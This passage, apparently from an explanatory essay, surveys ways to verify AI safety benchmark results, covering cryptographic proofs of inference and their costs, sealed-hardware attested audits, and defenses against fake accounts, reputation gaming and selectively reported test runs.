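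In 2024, generating these proofs was far too slow for real chatbots. One proof for a language model with 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds, and each token required its own proof. A 500-token answer would have taken 16 days if the proofs ran one after another.

Costs have fallen enormously since then. *Sable* (2026), published in November, reports between 0.48 and 0.75 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) of proving time per parameter and token on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with about 32 billion parameters. At that rate, the 240,000 tokens of a 400-prompt refusal test would take

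32 billion × 240,000 × 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds,

or between one hour and 1.6 hours. An amateur could wait that long. However, Sable doesn't guarantee that the proof keeps the parameters secret, so it suits open-weight models best. A rival system called FlashProve does keep them secret. It takes 0.56 picoseconds for each parameter the model actually uses on a token, though with fairly short texts.

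Timings of these systems are hard to compare. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured 33.6 seconds for an older system, zkLLM, on a seven-billion-parameter model with 1,024 tokens, which is 341 times as long as running the model normally. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388.3 seconds for zkLLM on a model of the same size. Differences in hardware and settings could explain the gap, as they often do with safety scores.

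Proving only part of the computation is another way to save time. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes proofs for a random sample of the layers, or successive stages of calculation, that a model uses to produce a single answer, and it includes one run on Llama-2-70B. Even one sampled layer should expose a company that substituted an entirely different model, because every layer would change, but a check of ten layers would miss a change to just one layer in 80 87.5% of the time.

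### Sealed hardware

Another method needs less computation but relies on special processors. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a chip that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software running inside.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used sealed hardware to run safety benchmarks. The tester submits encrypted prompts and test code, and the developer submits the encrypted model. The hardware runs the test and releases one score, with a signed record of the fingerprints of the model, prompts and code. Anyone can find that record in a public log. If the developer also serves the model from sealed hardware, customers can check that their answers come from the model that got the score.

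The prototype ran a compressed model with eight billion parameters on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on a graphics chip (GPU) without sealing. The paper's introduction puts the ratio to GPU costs at 21.7, but according to the paper's prices, that figure compares ordinary processors with GPUs and leaves out the cost of sealing.

Newer GPUs can do the sealing themselves. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a slowdown of 1% to 3% on Nvidia's B200 with a good configuration, and 30% to 40% with standard software settings. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in a low figure, but even a 40% slowdown would add only about $10 to a $25 test. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described sealed GPUs as unable to work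 together on one model, which would have ruled out the largest systems. Asad and Grunseid's measurements include encrypted traffic between GPUs, so this limit seems to be disappearing.

The main obstacle for users is now access. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offers sealed execution through the interface customers use to reach models. Users can rent sealed hardware to test an open-weight model, but a sealed test of a closed model needs the company's cooperation, as in Google's trial with MLCommons.

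Readers also have to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack sealed hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' chips. A forger would then have to break every maker's chip, though breaking any one would be enough to steal the model or the prompts.

Neither method shows that the test was any good. South and colleagues write that a proof of this kind is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". The proof would still be valid if the prompts were ambiguous or the model had trained on them. If an AI grades the answers, its verdicts need their own proof, or it has to run inside the sealed area too. A tester could also run a test 20 times with different random choices and publish a valid proof of the best run, unless the rules fix those choices in advance.

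### Fake accounts, reputations and rivals

Matching results from many accounts are persuasive only if the accounts belong to different people. Suppose a pass on a weak test multiplies the odds by 1.9. Ten passes on ten independent tests by unconnected people would multiply them by about 600. Ten passes posted by one person with ten accounts might count as no more than one pass, and would count for nothing if that person made them up.

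*Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) points out that Hugging Face accounts are easy to create. Some leaderboards therefore examine submissions more closely if the sender's identity is unconfirmed. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for models that analyse tables of data, is stricter. Its maintainers rerun results before adding them to the main ranking and list unverified results separately. Safety benchmarks could do the same, although their maintainers would have to pay for the reruns.

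Reputation systems give more weight to people with a good record. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) describes a prototype in which reviewers rate the quality of each contributed test, and ratings from reviewers with better reputations count for more. Contributors must also register a fingerprint of their test and scoring rule before the models answer, so they can't drop awkward questions afterwards. But someone can build a reputation through years of honest work and then take money to report one false result, and reviewers may mark down an accurate result because it contradicts what they believe.

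*TRUST* (2026) claims that registering commitments in this way and spreading the testing among many parties would stop companies from submitting only their best-scoring versions. That seems too optimistic, because a registered commitment locks in only what somebody submitted, and a company can still run unregistered tests in private.

Unlike neutral users, rival companies have a motive to expose inflated scores, and a model's developer has a motive to expose unfairly bad ones. Suppose a rival reruns every prominent test, publicly contradicts 80% of the false results, and wrongly contradicts 2% of the true ones. The rival is then 4.9 times as likely to stay silent about a true result as about a false one (0.98 / 0.20). If no rival has tested an obscure model, their silence is not evidence that its reported results are true.

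Opponents can cheat too, by choosing settings that produce the result they want. The best protection is for both sides to agree on the prompts, the grader, the settings and the margin for chance before either runs the test. If their scores still differ, they can compare logs to find the answers they disagree on.
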